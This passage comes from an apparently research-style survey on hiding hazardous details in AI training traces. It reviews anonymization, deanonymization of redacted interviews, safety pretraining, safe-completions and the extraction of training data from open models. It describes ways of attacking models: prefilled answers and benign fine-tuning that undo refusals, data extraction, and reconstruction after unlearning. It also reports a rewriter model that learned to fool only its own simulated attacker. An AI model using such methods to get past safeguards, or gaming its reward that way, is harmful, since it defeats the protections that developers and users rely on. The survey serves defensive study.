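| Two rewrites | 77% / 46% | 81% / 38% | 69% / 56% |

GPT-5-mini achieved the best security of the eleven models with these methods, 81% after two rewrites. The rewrites still left about a fifth of the forbidden propositions inferable, and they destroyed more than three-fifths of the permitted ones. Masking removed at most about half of the forbidden propositions.

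The rewritten texts read well despite these losses. One rewrite by GPT-4.1 kept only 55.1% of the permitted propositions, but an AI judge gave it 94.8 out of 100 for readability. Someone skimming generalized traces could easily miss how much content they had lost.

The judge in *RedacBench* is given the proposition and only has to confirm it, which is easier than discovering it, as a real attacker must. But the judge also has less information, because it gets each text alone, while an attacker could use the web and compare other texts.

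### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

The rewriting in both studies follows a method that Staab and colleagues developed. One language model acts as the attacker, infers personal facts about the writer and identifies the clues it used. A second model removes or generalizes those clues. The first model then attacks the new version, and the cycle repeats until it can infer nothing more or a set number of rounds has passed. Three rounds reduced the attacker's accuracy from 66.3% to 45.3%. In a separate comparison, people consistently preferred the rewritten texts to those from conventional tools.

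A privacy tool that sends private text to another company's model creates a new risk. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) describes a small model that runs on the user's own computer, where it both anonymizes text and tests what an attacker could still infer from it. It performs as well as GPT-4o or better.

In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) improved on this by rewarding a small model directly for defeating the attacker and preserving the text. They used invented online comments labeled with eight attributes: age, education, gender, income, location, marital status, occupation and place of birth. With the most private settings, a strong attacker's accuracy fell from 62% to 19.5%. On a harder set, where the clues were in the context, it fell from 78% to 33%. But the judge's score for preserved meaning fell from 1 to 0.42 on the first set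 and to 0.36 on the second.

In one failed design, they penalized the model only when the simulated attacker guessed correctly. The model learned to reword clues just enough to mislead that attacker, and a stronger attacker recovered the information still in the text. Penalizing every confident guess, right or wrong, forced the model to remove the clues. A developer who tests generalized traces only against the attacker used to produce them could likewise miss details that a stronger attacker could recover.

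Less extreme rewriting can offer a better tradeoff between protection and usefulness. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) compares five levels of strictness, which gives five points on a curve like the risk-utility frontier. As the rules became stricter, the attacker's accuracy fell and the text gradually became less useful. At the middle levels, the attacker learned substantially less while the text stayed fairly useful.

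### Identifying people in redacted interviews

A simulated attacker that guesses someone's age or job is weaker than one that can search the web for the person. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. A language model with web search matched six of those 24 interviews to specific publications. Some of the publications were theses or dissertations, which have a single author and so identify the person interviewed. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

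Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts released and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The six matches are therefore weak evidence against careful generalization, but they do show that light redaction gives little protection.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified matches for 43 (3.4%). They did not know who the participants were and so could not tell how many an attack had missed, so they generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. The best attackers identified 47% to 48% of these people. Three models identified between 15% and 28% without searching the web. People with public profiles are easier to find than most, so these rates probably overstate the risk to ordinary participants.

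Wen and Li then masked the named entities in a sample of the transcripts in which attackers had identified the person. At least one attacker still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Replacing revealing details with plausible false ones halved average accuracy, though several models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors.

More careful rewriting does much better. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) took 53 of the real interviews in which an attack had found the participant or a small group, such as a paper's authors. They protected these interviews in various ways and attacked them again with three models. The last column shows how much of the information useful to a researcher remained.

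| Protection | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and other standard identifiers | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| Repeated rewriting, eight fixed attributes | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, attributes chosen for each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Differentially private word replacement, ε = 10 | 0 | 0.0% |

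In AURA, Li and colleagues' own method, a model with web access first lists what might identify the particular participant, in addition to the eight standard attributes. Later steps mask the revealing passages, fill the gaps with safer wording and choose the version that leaks least. When Li and colleagues limited AURA to the eight standard attributes, with GPT-4.1 doing the rewriting, attackers identified between 8 and 14 participants. Most of the gain in privacy therefore seems to come from the tailored list, which fits the results from the edX data and from the test by Xu and colleagues.

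The AURA results are the strongest evidence so far that generalized prose can resist a capable attacker and remain useful. However, AURA provides no formal guarantee, and attackers can try again on a published transcript as their models improve.

### Publishing only summaries

A data holder can also withhold the individual texts and publish descriptions of groups of similar ones. Anthropic built a system for this purpose. *Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports an attack on a local copy of that system that recovered the medical history in up to 65% of synthetic target chats. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks examining summaries of real chats and re-identified no one. Annamalai and colleagues argue that this audit does not rule out their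 result, because it did not assume a strong enough attacker.

The auditors linked one group of chats to a popular open-source project because the summary had kept some of the project's distinctive phrasing. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, because many unrelated people use the project. It still plans to require more users in each group, which is a sensible way to protect people because a minimum group size hides details that only a few chats contain. It would not hide a hazardous technique that appears in hundreds of traces, since that would pass any reasonable minimum.

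### Traces that explain themselves

Reasoning traces are particularly prone to the problem with Alice's messages because they restate, justify and check earlier steps. Suppose a rewriter replaces the water trick in a bread recipe with "add the water at a suitable stage" but leaves in a later remark that the dough will feel too stiff for the first ten minutes and that this is normal. The remark gives no amount of water and contains nothing a word filter would catch, but a baker could infer from it that some of the water is still to come. The rewriter therefore has to generalize the remark as well as the step.

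Doing so requires reading the whole trace. When *RedacBench* gave GPT-4.1-nano each text one piece at a time, security fell from 64.1% to 55.2%, because the model lacked the later passages that would make some details revealing. Developers may be tempted to split long traces in the same way.

The loop of attacking and rewriting could be adapted to traces, since the developer has the originals and can check a simulated attacker's guesses against them. But this check would miss guesses that differ from the original and would still work, such as the 210-degree loaf. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh's rule of penalizing any confident guess would help, because it does not depend on a match. The simulated attacker would also need at least as much expertise in the subject as the people the developer is worried about. Otherwise it might recover nothing from a trace that an expert could easily complete.

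The interviews with scientists suggest that a generalized technical trace could also lead a reader to its source, without the reader having to reconstruct anything. Li used participants' descriptions of their research to find papers that contained the details, and found that even high-level descriptions can be enough. By the relative test, such a trace would contribute only a pointer to public information, but that pointer could be most of the help needed by someone who did not know what to look for. A developer would have to generalize whatever makes the source recognizable, which may include parts of the trace that are harmless in themselves.

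## Training models on rewritten text and high-level answers

The attacks on redacted interviews started from published text. A developer who keeps safety traces private exposes only the model trained on them, so an attacker has to extract the missing details from the model. Three projects from 2025 and 2026 come closest to testing generalized details in this setting. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University rewrote harmful web pages before training on them, OpenAI rewarded a model for useful answers that leave out dangerous detail, and a group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison checked whether high-level answers are safe. All three measured how models behave, but none tried to reconstruct removed details.

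### Rewriting the web

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and then teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) moved some of the safety work into pretraining. They used two classifiers to score web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and kept the higher score for each page. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, then rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 as educational material for middle school students, such as podcast scripts, textbook chapters and conversations between a parent and child. The resulting dataset, SafeWeb, contains over 100 billion tokens. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were.

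Llama turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned the dialogues into short moral lessons. A page scores 4 for detailed references to illegal activities and 5 for instructions for them. The pages most like a dangerous recipe therefore mostly became refusals, while the rewriting in SafeWeb dealt with milder material, such as stereotypes or brief mentions of weapons.

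Maini and colleagues wanted the rewritten text to be informative. They first asked the model for a high-level overview that avoided explicit details, but abandoned that prompt because the results were "overly sanitized" and often skipped critical details. In the prompt that worked better, they told the model to filter out harmful content at its discretion, but also to "retain as much knowledge as possible" and to explain why each sensitive idea was sensitive.

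This is closer to reframing than to abstraction. Abstraction changes "bake at 230 °C" to "bake hot", while reframing might keep the 230 °C and add that an oven that hot can cause serious burns, so children should never use one alone. Training on the reframed version may well improve a model's behavior, but the text still reveals the temperature.

The prompts also required every sentence to be safe on its own. Like the edX team's separate checks, this rule can miss what the parts reveal together, since a recipe can consist entirely of individually harmless sentences.

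### Safer behavior and about the same ability

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of this text, then gave them all similar instruction and safety training. After that, only 1.6% of harmful requests succeeded against a model pretrained on ordinary web text, and 0.7% against one pretrained on the full safety mixture. The researchers then fine-tuned the models, or trained them a little further, on school mathematics problems. The problems are harmless, but such training often weakens a model's refusals. The next table shows how often harmful requests succeeded afterward and the average score on nine general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

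| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusals and moral lessons | 23.0% | 42.9% |

(One passage in the paper gives the last success rate as 20.0%, but the charts show 23.0%.)

The researchers reduced the rate further, to 8.3%, by scattering a warning tag through unsafe text during pretraining and adding a search procedure when the finished model wrote an answer. The search discarded the half of the possible continuations that were most likely to lead to the tag. This protects a model that the developer runs, but someone who has the weights can generate text without the search, so 23.0% is the more relevant figure for that attacker.

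Surprisingly, training only on safe pages made the model in the table less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. A follow-up by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, reports a similar result from introducing the rewritten pages and refusals at different points in pretraining. With ordinary text generation, the models that had seen only safe pages were the least safe before instruction training, and those that got the new material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest.

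These results don't show whether the models know less. The classifier used to judge the answers checks whether each one is a clear instance of the harmful behavior, not whether it is correct or contains a detail that the rewriting removed. It could count a fluent recipe with the wrong temperature as a successful attack, and it would count a refusal as safe even if the model knew the right temperature.

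The general tests can't settle whether rewritten pages pass on many facts. Maini and colleagues found that adding rewritten pages to the safe ones lowered the score on a trivia test from 34.6% to 33.0%. In the follow-up, the model trained on rewritten pages and refusals from the start scored 12.7%, while the one trained only on safe pages scored 6.0%. The second result could mean that rewritten pages pass on many facts, as Sam and colleagues intended, but the first doesn't support this. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) tested whether other models could acquire the safe habits of the Carnegie Mellon model. It cautions that its results do not guarantee "complete removal of hazardous knowledge".

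### A test with invented drugs

With real web text, it is hard to know whether a model learned a fact from a rewritten page or from somewhere else. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, avoided this problem by inventing a medical world in which drugs, alone or in pairs, lead to good or bad outcomes. They treated text as harmful only if it started from a bad outcome and named a drug that causes it. Text that started from a drug and listed its bad effects counted as safe, because patients need to know about side effects.

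They pretrained small models, with 135 million parameters, on several versions of this world and taught them to refuse harmful questions. They then tried two attacks on the models. One supplied the opening of the answer so that the model would continue it instead of refusing, and the other fine-tuned the model on harmless data.

The attacks succeeded 43.0% and 62.0% of the time when the researchers used a template to rewrite the harmful statements as warnings that the outcome was dangerous, and 30.6% and 43.2% of the time when they deleted those statements. Rewriting did worse, probably because the warnings left the connection between drug and outcome in the text. Deletion did not fully work either, since the models could still work backward from the side effects. Only removing every mention of a bad outcome brought both rates close to zero, but it also cut accuracy on harmless questions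 from 73.5% to 53.9%.

Li and colleagues' own method did much better on these measures. They deleted the harmful statements, kept the side effects, and inserted a short safety verdict after each passage to teach the model to check its own writing. The attacks then succeeded 7.6% and 2.2% of the time, and the model answered 75.0% of harmless questions correctly. But the training text still contained the facts needed to work out a harmful answer, so these low rates are evidence that the model stops itself, not that it lacks the knowledge. The attackers could send prompts and fine-tuning data to the developer's service but had no direct access to the weights.

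The invented-world experiment is the most direct evidence available that a model can learn a dangerous fact from text presented as a warning. It is weaker evidence about generalizing hazardous details, because the template labeled the fact but left it just as specific. Replacing each drug with a broad class of drugs would have tested this better.

### Rewarding answers that leave out the detail

OpenAI's safe-completions apply something like generalization to a model's answers instead of its training text. OpenAI's earlier method taught models to either comply or refuse depending on what the user seemed to want. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the problem with that method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They gave o3, which was trained this way, two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks. The model answered the neutral request in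 full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

The newer training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, has two stages. In the first, a model receives a request and the relevant safety policy, reasons about the policy, and then answers directly, gives high-level guidance without operational detail, or refuses and suggests an alternative. A second model discards examples with unsafe answers. The developers then train the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers, leaving the policy out of the prompt so that the model learns to recall it.

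In the second stage, the model practices on further requests, and two graders score each final answer. The safety score s is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a serious violation, and in between for a minor one. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can earn it by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal well and offering a useful alternative. The reward is the product:

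r = h × s

Suppose the policy forbids revealing the baking temperature for bread. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe with "230 °C" | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full recipe with "a little above 220 °C" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Recipe with "bake hot" | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The formula rewards a general answer more than either a full recipe or a bare refusal. But it can also reward a revealing hint more than a vaguer answer if the safety grader treats the hint as a minor violation. Among answers that fully comply with the policy, the most helpful one scores highest, so the model learns to give as much detail as the policy allows. Publishers follow the same logic when they generalize a table no more than necessary, and Cohen's downcoding attack exploited it.

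The graders see only the request and the final answer, so they can't penalize the model for dangerous details in its reasoning. If anyone later collects that reasoning as training data, those details could be included.

The policy's test is "meaningful facilitation", or whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. A broad overview of how car thieves work is acceptable, for example, but if the user states a harmful aim, the model should refuse to give even general information.

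### How GPT-5 compared with o3

OpenAI tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. According to automated graders, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts (those with both innocent and harmful uses) and 10 points on malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful.

These two models differ in much besides their safety training, so Yuan and colleagues also trained a matched pair that differed only in that training. For both pairs, three to five people per comparison judged answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's safety policy. They rated the safety of each answer and chose the more helpful one, with ties allowed.

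| Model | Answers rated safe | Chosen as more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |
| Matched model trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model trained on safe-completions | 90% | 53% |

The matched pair suggests that the training itself accounts for most of the gain in helpfulness. Its effect on safety is smaller and less consistent. In automated grading, safety improved on dual-use prompts, changed little on malicious prompts overall, and declined slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity.

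The failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* attributes the change to models being more cautious even when they comply.

That is good evidence that a model can learn to omit dangerous detail and still be useful, but much weaker evidence that the omitted detail is hard to recover. The graders scored each answer separately, while an attacker can ask twenty related questions and combine the answers. The people who judged safety had a good record on office-type tasks, but an expert might see that a harmless-looking outline supplies the one step they were missing.

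For example, GPT-5 withheld the numbers in its answer about fireworks, but advised the user to get them from the manufacturers' data sheets and offered to write out the calculation with the values left blank. This is excellent advice for a licensed professional. How much it would help anyone else depends on whether they already knew what to calculate and where to look, which a grader cannot tell from the answer alone.

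### Are high-level answers safe?

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, directly tested the assumption behind high-level answers. Their benchmark has 805 prompts in 115 sets. Each set keeps the task the same and varies the apparent intent, with one benign prompt, one malicious prompt, one dual-use prompt, and four rewordings of the dual-use prompt. They tested 20 models and sorted the answers to dual-use prompts into four types. Refusals, at about 2%, were too rare to analyze.

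| Type of answer to a dual-use prompt | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer on the requested topic | 22.0% | 58.1% |
| Concrete answer to a reframed, safer task | 54.2% | 18.7% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 21.6% | 52.1% |

High-level answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones. Uppaal and colleagues concluded that abstraction alone does not reliably make an answer safe, because an abstract answer can still reveal mechanisms, weak points or strategy. They recommend reframing the request as a safer task and answering that task concretely.

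A reframed answer in *OpenSafeIntent* changes the task and can drop the original content altogether, whereas SafeWeb's prompts try to keep the original ideas and change how the text presents them. If the temperature in the bread recipe is the dangerous detail, a SafeWeb rewrite might still include it, while a reframed answer could leave out the recipe entirely.

| Method | Example | What happens to the temperature |
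|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | "Bake hot until done." | It becomes vague, but a baker can guess it |
| Reframing as in SafeWeb | "Bakers use 230 °C, which can cause serious burns." | It stays |
| Reframing as in *OpenSafeIntent* | "Here is how to avoid burns when you use an oven." | It disappears, because the new task doesn't need it |

The results by type of task fit this explanation. Models were less consistently safe when asked to explain or troubleshoot something than when asked for a plan or procedure. Instructions look dangerous, so models may be more careful with them. The remark about stiff dough that could reveal the water trick was one such explanation.

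Small changes in wording also affected whether models answered safely. The average model answered all five wordings of a dual-use prompt safely in 53.2% of cases, all five unsafely in 21.4%, and inconsistently in the rest. An attacker who tries all five would therefore get at least one unsafe answer about 47% of the time, compared with roughly 34% for a single attempt, a rate inferred from the table.

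### Does the comparison hold up?

The conclusion that abstraction is unreliable seems right, but the figures do not show that a high-level answer is as dangerous as a direct answer to the same prompt. The type of answer was left to the models, which may have given high-level answers to the riskiest prompts. That would make high-level answers look more dangerous than they would if both types were compared on the same prompts.

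Suppose that some prompts are hard and others easy, and that a high-level answer is always 20 points safer than a direct one.

| | Unsafe on hard prompts | Unsafe on easy prompts | Share given to hard prompts | Unsafe overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level answers | 70% | 20% | 76% | 58% |
| Direct answers | 90% | 40% | 24% | 52% |

In these invented figures, abstraction helps on every prompt, yet the overall rates match the published ones. The figures assume a strong imbalance in which types of answer each prompt gets, and the real imbalance may be smaller. Uppaal and colleagues could check this by comparing different types of answer to the same prompt, since all 20 models answered the same dual-use prompts. Instructing each model to answer every prompt in all three ways would be an even better test.

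Selection could also explain part of the advantage of reframed answers, though the gap of about 39 points is harder to attribute to selection. The label also depends partly on safety, because an answer counts as reframed only if it addresses a safer task. A low unsafe rate is therefore expected, and the 18.7% of reframed answers that were still unsafe may be the more informative figure.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped filter the prompts, graded the answers and was one of the models tested. A comparison with four human graders suggests that it underrated harm, rather than marking abstract answers as unsafe merely because the topic sounded dangerous. On dual-use prompts, Claude scored harm 0.71 points lower than the human graders did, on a scale from 0 to 3. If it was equally lenient on all types of answers, the true unsafe rates would be higher than the published ones. But the comparison covered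 answers from only one model and did not separate the types, so it cannot show whether Claude judged high-level answers more harshly than direct ones. The human graders were computer science undergraduates, who may not have known which hints would help an expert in biology or chemistry.

The unsafe rate also ignores severity. A high-level answer that reveals a little can count as unsafe, just like a direct answer that reveals everything. High-level answers could therefore fail as often as direct ones but do much less damage, which would fit OpenAI's finding that GPT-5's failures were less severe than o3's.

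*WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for models that help people find information, has a rule for judging whether an incomplete answer is safe that is closer to the problem of reconstruction. Its graders accept an answer that stays conceptual and leaves a would-be attacker to supply all the key steps, but fail an incomplete answer that is precise enough to "substantially narrow the search space". Under this rule, "bake hot" might be acceptable for an unfamiliar food, where "hot" could mean many things, but not for bread. To apply the rule, graders still have to know how large the search space was to begin with.

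### Risk and usefulness on different scales

Only some of these results can be plotted as risk against usefulness. In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, the mixture of safe and rewritten pages had lower risk and slightly higher test scores than either ordinary web text or safe pages alone, so neither of those is on the risk-utility frontier by these measures. Adding refusals and moral lessons cut the success rate of harmful requests by another 10.6 points and the average test score by 0.6 points. The differences in risk are large, but all four test averages are within a point of each other, so the differences in usefulness may be due to chance.

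OpenAI's safe-completion training also improved both measures, since people rated the model as slightly safer and much more helpful than a matched model trained to refuse. Comparing only two models doesn't show how much helpfulness falls with each further reduction in detail. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train versions with stricter and looser policies.

*OpenSafeIntent* is harder to interpret because its main score multiplies safety by helpfulness. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.56 out of 1, and the average was 0.42. A score of 0.56 could belong to a model that is always safe and moderately helpful or to one that is very helpful and often unsafe. Uppaal and colleagues report the risk of each type of answer but not its helpfulness. When a model answered both the benign and the dual-use prompt safely, the dual-use answer scored only 0.04 lower for helpfulness, which suggests that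 caution need not make answers much less helpful.

The risk measures also differ. A model's willingness to answer a harmful request, a reviewer's opinion of an answer, and an attacker's chance of recovering a missing detail can each change independently. Researchers could measure the chance of recovery using invented facts like those in Li and colleagues' medical world. They could train one model on exact statements, one on statements that name only a broad class of drug, and one with the statements deleted, and then attack all three. If attackers recovered the exact drug more often from the second model than from the third, the difference would measure how much the generalized text revealed.

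## Recovering post-training data from open models

Measuring how much of a generalized detail a model has kept requires a way to extract training text from it. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this with ordinary post-training data, which developers use after pretraining to teach a model to follow instructions, solve problems and behave safely. They found that the open models they studied, whose weights anyone can download, repeat a good deal of this text, often with small changes.

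### What came back from OLMo 2

Researchers can only recognize repeated training data if they have the original data for comparison. Barbero and colleagues therefore chose OLMo 2, whose developer publishes the training text as well as the weights. The main fine-tuning stage for the 13-billion-parameter version used about 939,000 questions and answers. The researchers had this version generate a million texts, without giving it the beginning of any training example to complete, and searched the fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each text.

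Barbero and colleagues measured how similar two texts were with an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical texts score 1, and the researchers counted anything above 0.95 as a match, a threshold they chose by reading pairs at different scores. A pair at 0.75 had little in common except that both were questions about songs from musicals. A pair at 0.94, just below the threshold, was two problems about friends sharing a pizza, with different numbers of slices.

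For comparison, they also scored 100,000 of the model's texts by spelling. One such score counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer text)

Matching by spelling, with the usual threshold of 0.9, gave a negligible match rate. Matching by meaning gave a much higher rate, which Barbero and colleagues show in a chart without giving a percentage. They estimate that matching by spelling undercounts the recoverable data at least tenfold, and they consider this estimate conservative. But ten times a negligible rate could still be modest, and in a sample of 1,000 texts the average closest match scored 0.892, below the threshold. The tenfold estimate is therefore better evidence that spelling is a poor measure than that most of the dataset is recoverable.

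Some training examples were much easier to recover than others. Those that existed in several versions or resembled text from earlier stages of training seemed to be more exposed. Repetition also makes exact copying more likely. When *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) prompted the newer OLMo 3 with the beginnings of training passages, the model exactly reproduced the next 50 tokens 0.2% of the time if the passage occurred once in the training data, and 2.8% of the time if it occurred ten times or more.

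Barbero and colleagues also tested whether the recovered text was useful for training. They fine-tuned a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted examples that another model had cleaned up, and compared it with one trained on the original data. Across eight tests, the scores averaged 49.7% with the extracted data and 50.9% with the original data. The largest drop was on a test of following precise instructions, from 66% with the original data to 50% with the extracted data. They don't report the model's scores before fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell how much of the original data's benefit the extracted data recovered.

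### Right in meaning, wrong in the number

The next table shows four of the published matches. In each, the model changed something that would seem minor, at least at first.

| Training example | What the model changed | Score by meaning | Score by spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find y if 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 = y, with five options | The four wrong options | 0.986 | 0.699 |
| How much did a man borrow if he paid 5,400 rupees in interest? | Left out the options and the working | 0.97 | 0.43 |
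| How tall is Emily, who was 55 inches last year? | 54 inches instead of 55, and a brother instead of a sister | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| What does a sari cost after two discounts? | The wrong options and the answer | 0.98 | not given |

The arithmetic question is the clearest example of why rewording offers little protection. The model's version has the same problem, method and answer, 5184, as the original. But its similarity to the original, measured by spelling, is well below 0.9, so a filter that looked for copied text would let it through. Rewording the training data has the same weakness, because a model can still learn any number that the new wording keeps, as with SafeWeb's reframed pages.

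The sari question, by contrast, scored 0.98 despite having the wrong numbers. The correct price is 342 rupees, but the model chose the option for 338 and ended its working with 324. Emily's final height is also an inch off. These errors hardly matter for Barbero and colleagues, who wanted to know whether the recovered text would be useful for training, because an exercise with different numbers can teach the same method. But in a hazardous procedure, the number may be the detail the developer wanted to hide.

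Scoring matches by spelling doesn't solve this. "Bake the loaf for 35 minutes at 230 °C" and the same sentence with 130 °C differ by one character in 38, so their similarity is 0.97, but the loaf baked at 130 °C would be raw. The tenfold estimate therefore can't be applied to dangerous quantities. Some of the additional matches preserve the critical value and others don't, so someone would have to check each one.

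### Memory or a good guess?

A model can also produce something close to a training example without having memorized it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that a match is evidence of memorization only if the model is less likely to produce comparable text it never saw. They gave a larger OLMo 2 model the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued with exactly the right ten tokens. It did so for 7.54% of passages in its training data and 1.84% of similar passages outside it, so about a quarter of the matches on training passages could have been predictions.

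The problem can be worse for computer code, because much of it is routine. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), a model completed 1.6% of a set of Python functions almost word for word, but a reference model that had not trained on that set did so for 1.2%.

Barbero and colleagues report no comparison with unseen text, and their results need one. The training set has 939,000 examples, many of them formulaic exercises, so it could easily contain one that closely resembles a newly invented problem about pizza by chance.

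That explanation does not work for every match. In the training example for the arithmetic question, the working had lost its superscripts, so 12³ appears as "(12)3" and 6⁴ as "64". The model's version has the same errors, which a model working out the answer for itself would be very unlikely to make. Barbero and colleagues also found word-for-word copies of training questions in the output of Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning. One copy, of a question about the quotient of two polynomials, had every coefficient right. This surprised them, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers and does not directly train it to reproduce the questions.

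The models memorized some of their post-training data, but nobody has measured how much of the semantic match rate comes from memorization. It is also unclear how far the results apply to safety data, because the published examples are mostly mathematics and reasoning exercises and there is no separate figure for safety examples. The attack requires control over the model's input format, which companies that run closed models normally don't give users.

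### The case for generalizing before training

The strongest argument for generalizing hazardous details before training is that, as Cooper and colleagues write, a model "can't have memorized something it never saw during training." If every safety trace contains only the instruction "bake hot", even a perfect attack on the model's memory of those traces recovers only "bake hot".

However clever the attack, a model trained on generalized traces can't reveal more than the traces themselves and the rest of its training data. For example, if the developer would have written "hot" whether the original temperature was 230 °C or 240 °C, the training text would be the same in both cases, and so would the model, apart from random variation in training. Nobody could work out the original temperature from the weights unless some other training text depended on it.

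The limit depends on how well the details were generalized. If traces give different ranges for the same temperature, an attacker can combine the ranges to narrow it down. The finding about examples that exist in several versions also suggests that a group of such traces might be easier to extract than a single trace.

Measures taken after training don't limit what an attacker can recover in the same way. Teaching a model to refuse leaves the detail in its weights, and someone who removes the refusals may be able to extract it. Some developers instead use "unlearning", which adjusts a trained model so that it forgets chosen text. *TRACE: Data-Free Text Reconstruction Attacks against Approximate Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), which is unrelated to the moderation study of the same name, found that someone with copies of a model from before and after unlearning could reconstruct much of the removed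 text.

Generalizing the traces now does not change an earlier model that learned from the original versions. If that model's weights are public, people will have copies that the developer cannot recall.

### When the detail comes from somewhere else

The argument's weak point is the model's other training data, because the model may know the hidden detail from web text or infer it from clues scattered across other documents.

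An experiment with novels shows how fine-tuning might recover a model's earlier training data. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three leading models on one author's books, then gave them plot summaries of passages from a book they had left out. The models reproduced parts of the missing book. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels drew out text from *The Handmaid's Tale* about as well as fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's books did. Since neither Woolf nor Murakami wrote that novel, the models had apparently learned its text in pretraining.

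The study's best-known result, that a model could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book, is doubtful. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the figure counts any run of five matching words, pooled over a hundred attempts at each passage. Researchers normally require at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, because shorter runs can easily be coincidence. The summaries might also have revealed some of the wording, and the researchers ran no test on books the models could not have seen. But Cooper accepts that the longest passages, some of them hundreds of words, are genuine extraction, which is enough to show that a model can fill in an outline from memory.

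A plot summary generalizes a page, much as "bake hot until done" generalizes a recipe. If a model's pretraining data included the full recipe, a generalized trace could cue the model to recall it. Like the interview descriptions that led to scientists' papers, such a cue would help most with a procedure that the attacker didn't know to ask about.

Removing the detail from pretraining data as well takes more than searching for its wording. The project *soft contamination* found that OLMo 3's training data contained items with the same meaning as questions from tests used to evaluate models. A hazardous detail could likewise survive in a passage that shares few words with the version the developer removed.

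Reinforcement learning adds another source, because the model generates its own reasoning during training. The dataset for Open-Reasoner-Zero contained only questions and answers, but when the model repeated a question, it followed it with a full reasoning trace. Suppose a model learned the water trick in pretraining and includes it in its reasoning about a generalized bread question during training. If the answer earns a reward, training may reinforce the reasoning that contained the trick, even though the developer never wrote the trick down. A developer would have to check the reasoning generated during training as well as the dataset.

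### Why rebuilt reasoning need not match

An attacker who can't extract a model's reasoning may still be able to build a useful substitute. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt reasoning traces from answers and short summaries, and the results only partly matched the hidden originals. Word overlap scored about 53 out of 100 in a test where the originals were available for comparison and the rebuilding model had learned from a weaker model's reasoning. Training on the rebuilt traces still raised one student model's score on difficult science and mathematics problems from 28.3% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% after training on the originals. A second student model did slightly better with the rebuilt traces than with the originals, scoring 24.2% against 23.8%.

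This is possible because a problem usually has many valid routes to its answer, and a student model can learn from a route that the original model never took. The student may even learn better from a rebuilt trace, since real reasoning contains false starts and dead ends, while a trace rebuilt from a known answer can go straight to it. In the bread example, one trace might start from dough that is too slack to knead, and another from the fact that flour takes time to absorb water. The two could have few words in common, and a student could still learn from either one to hold back some of the water.

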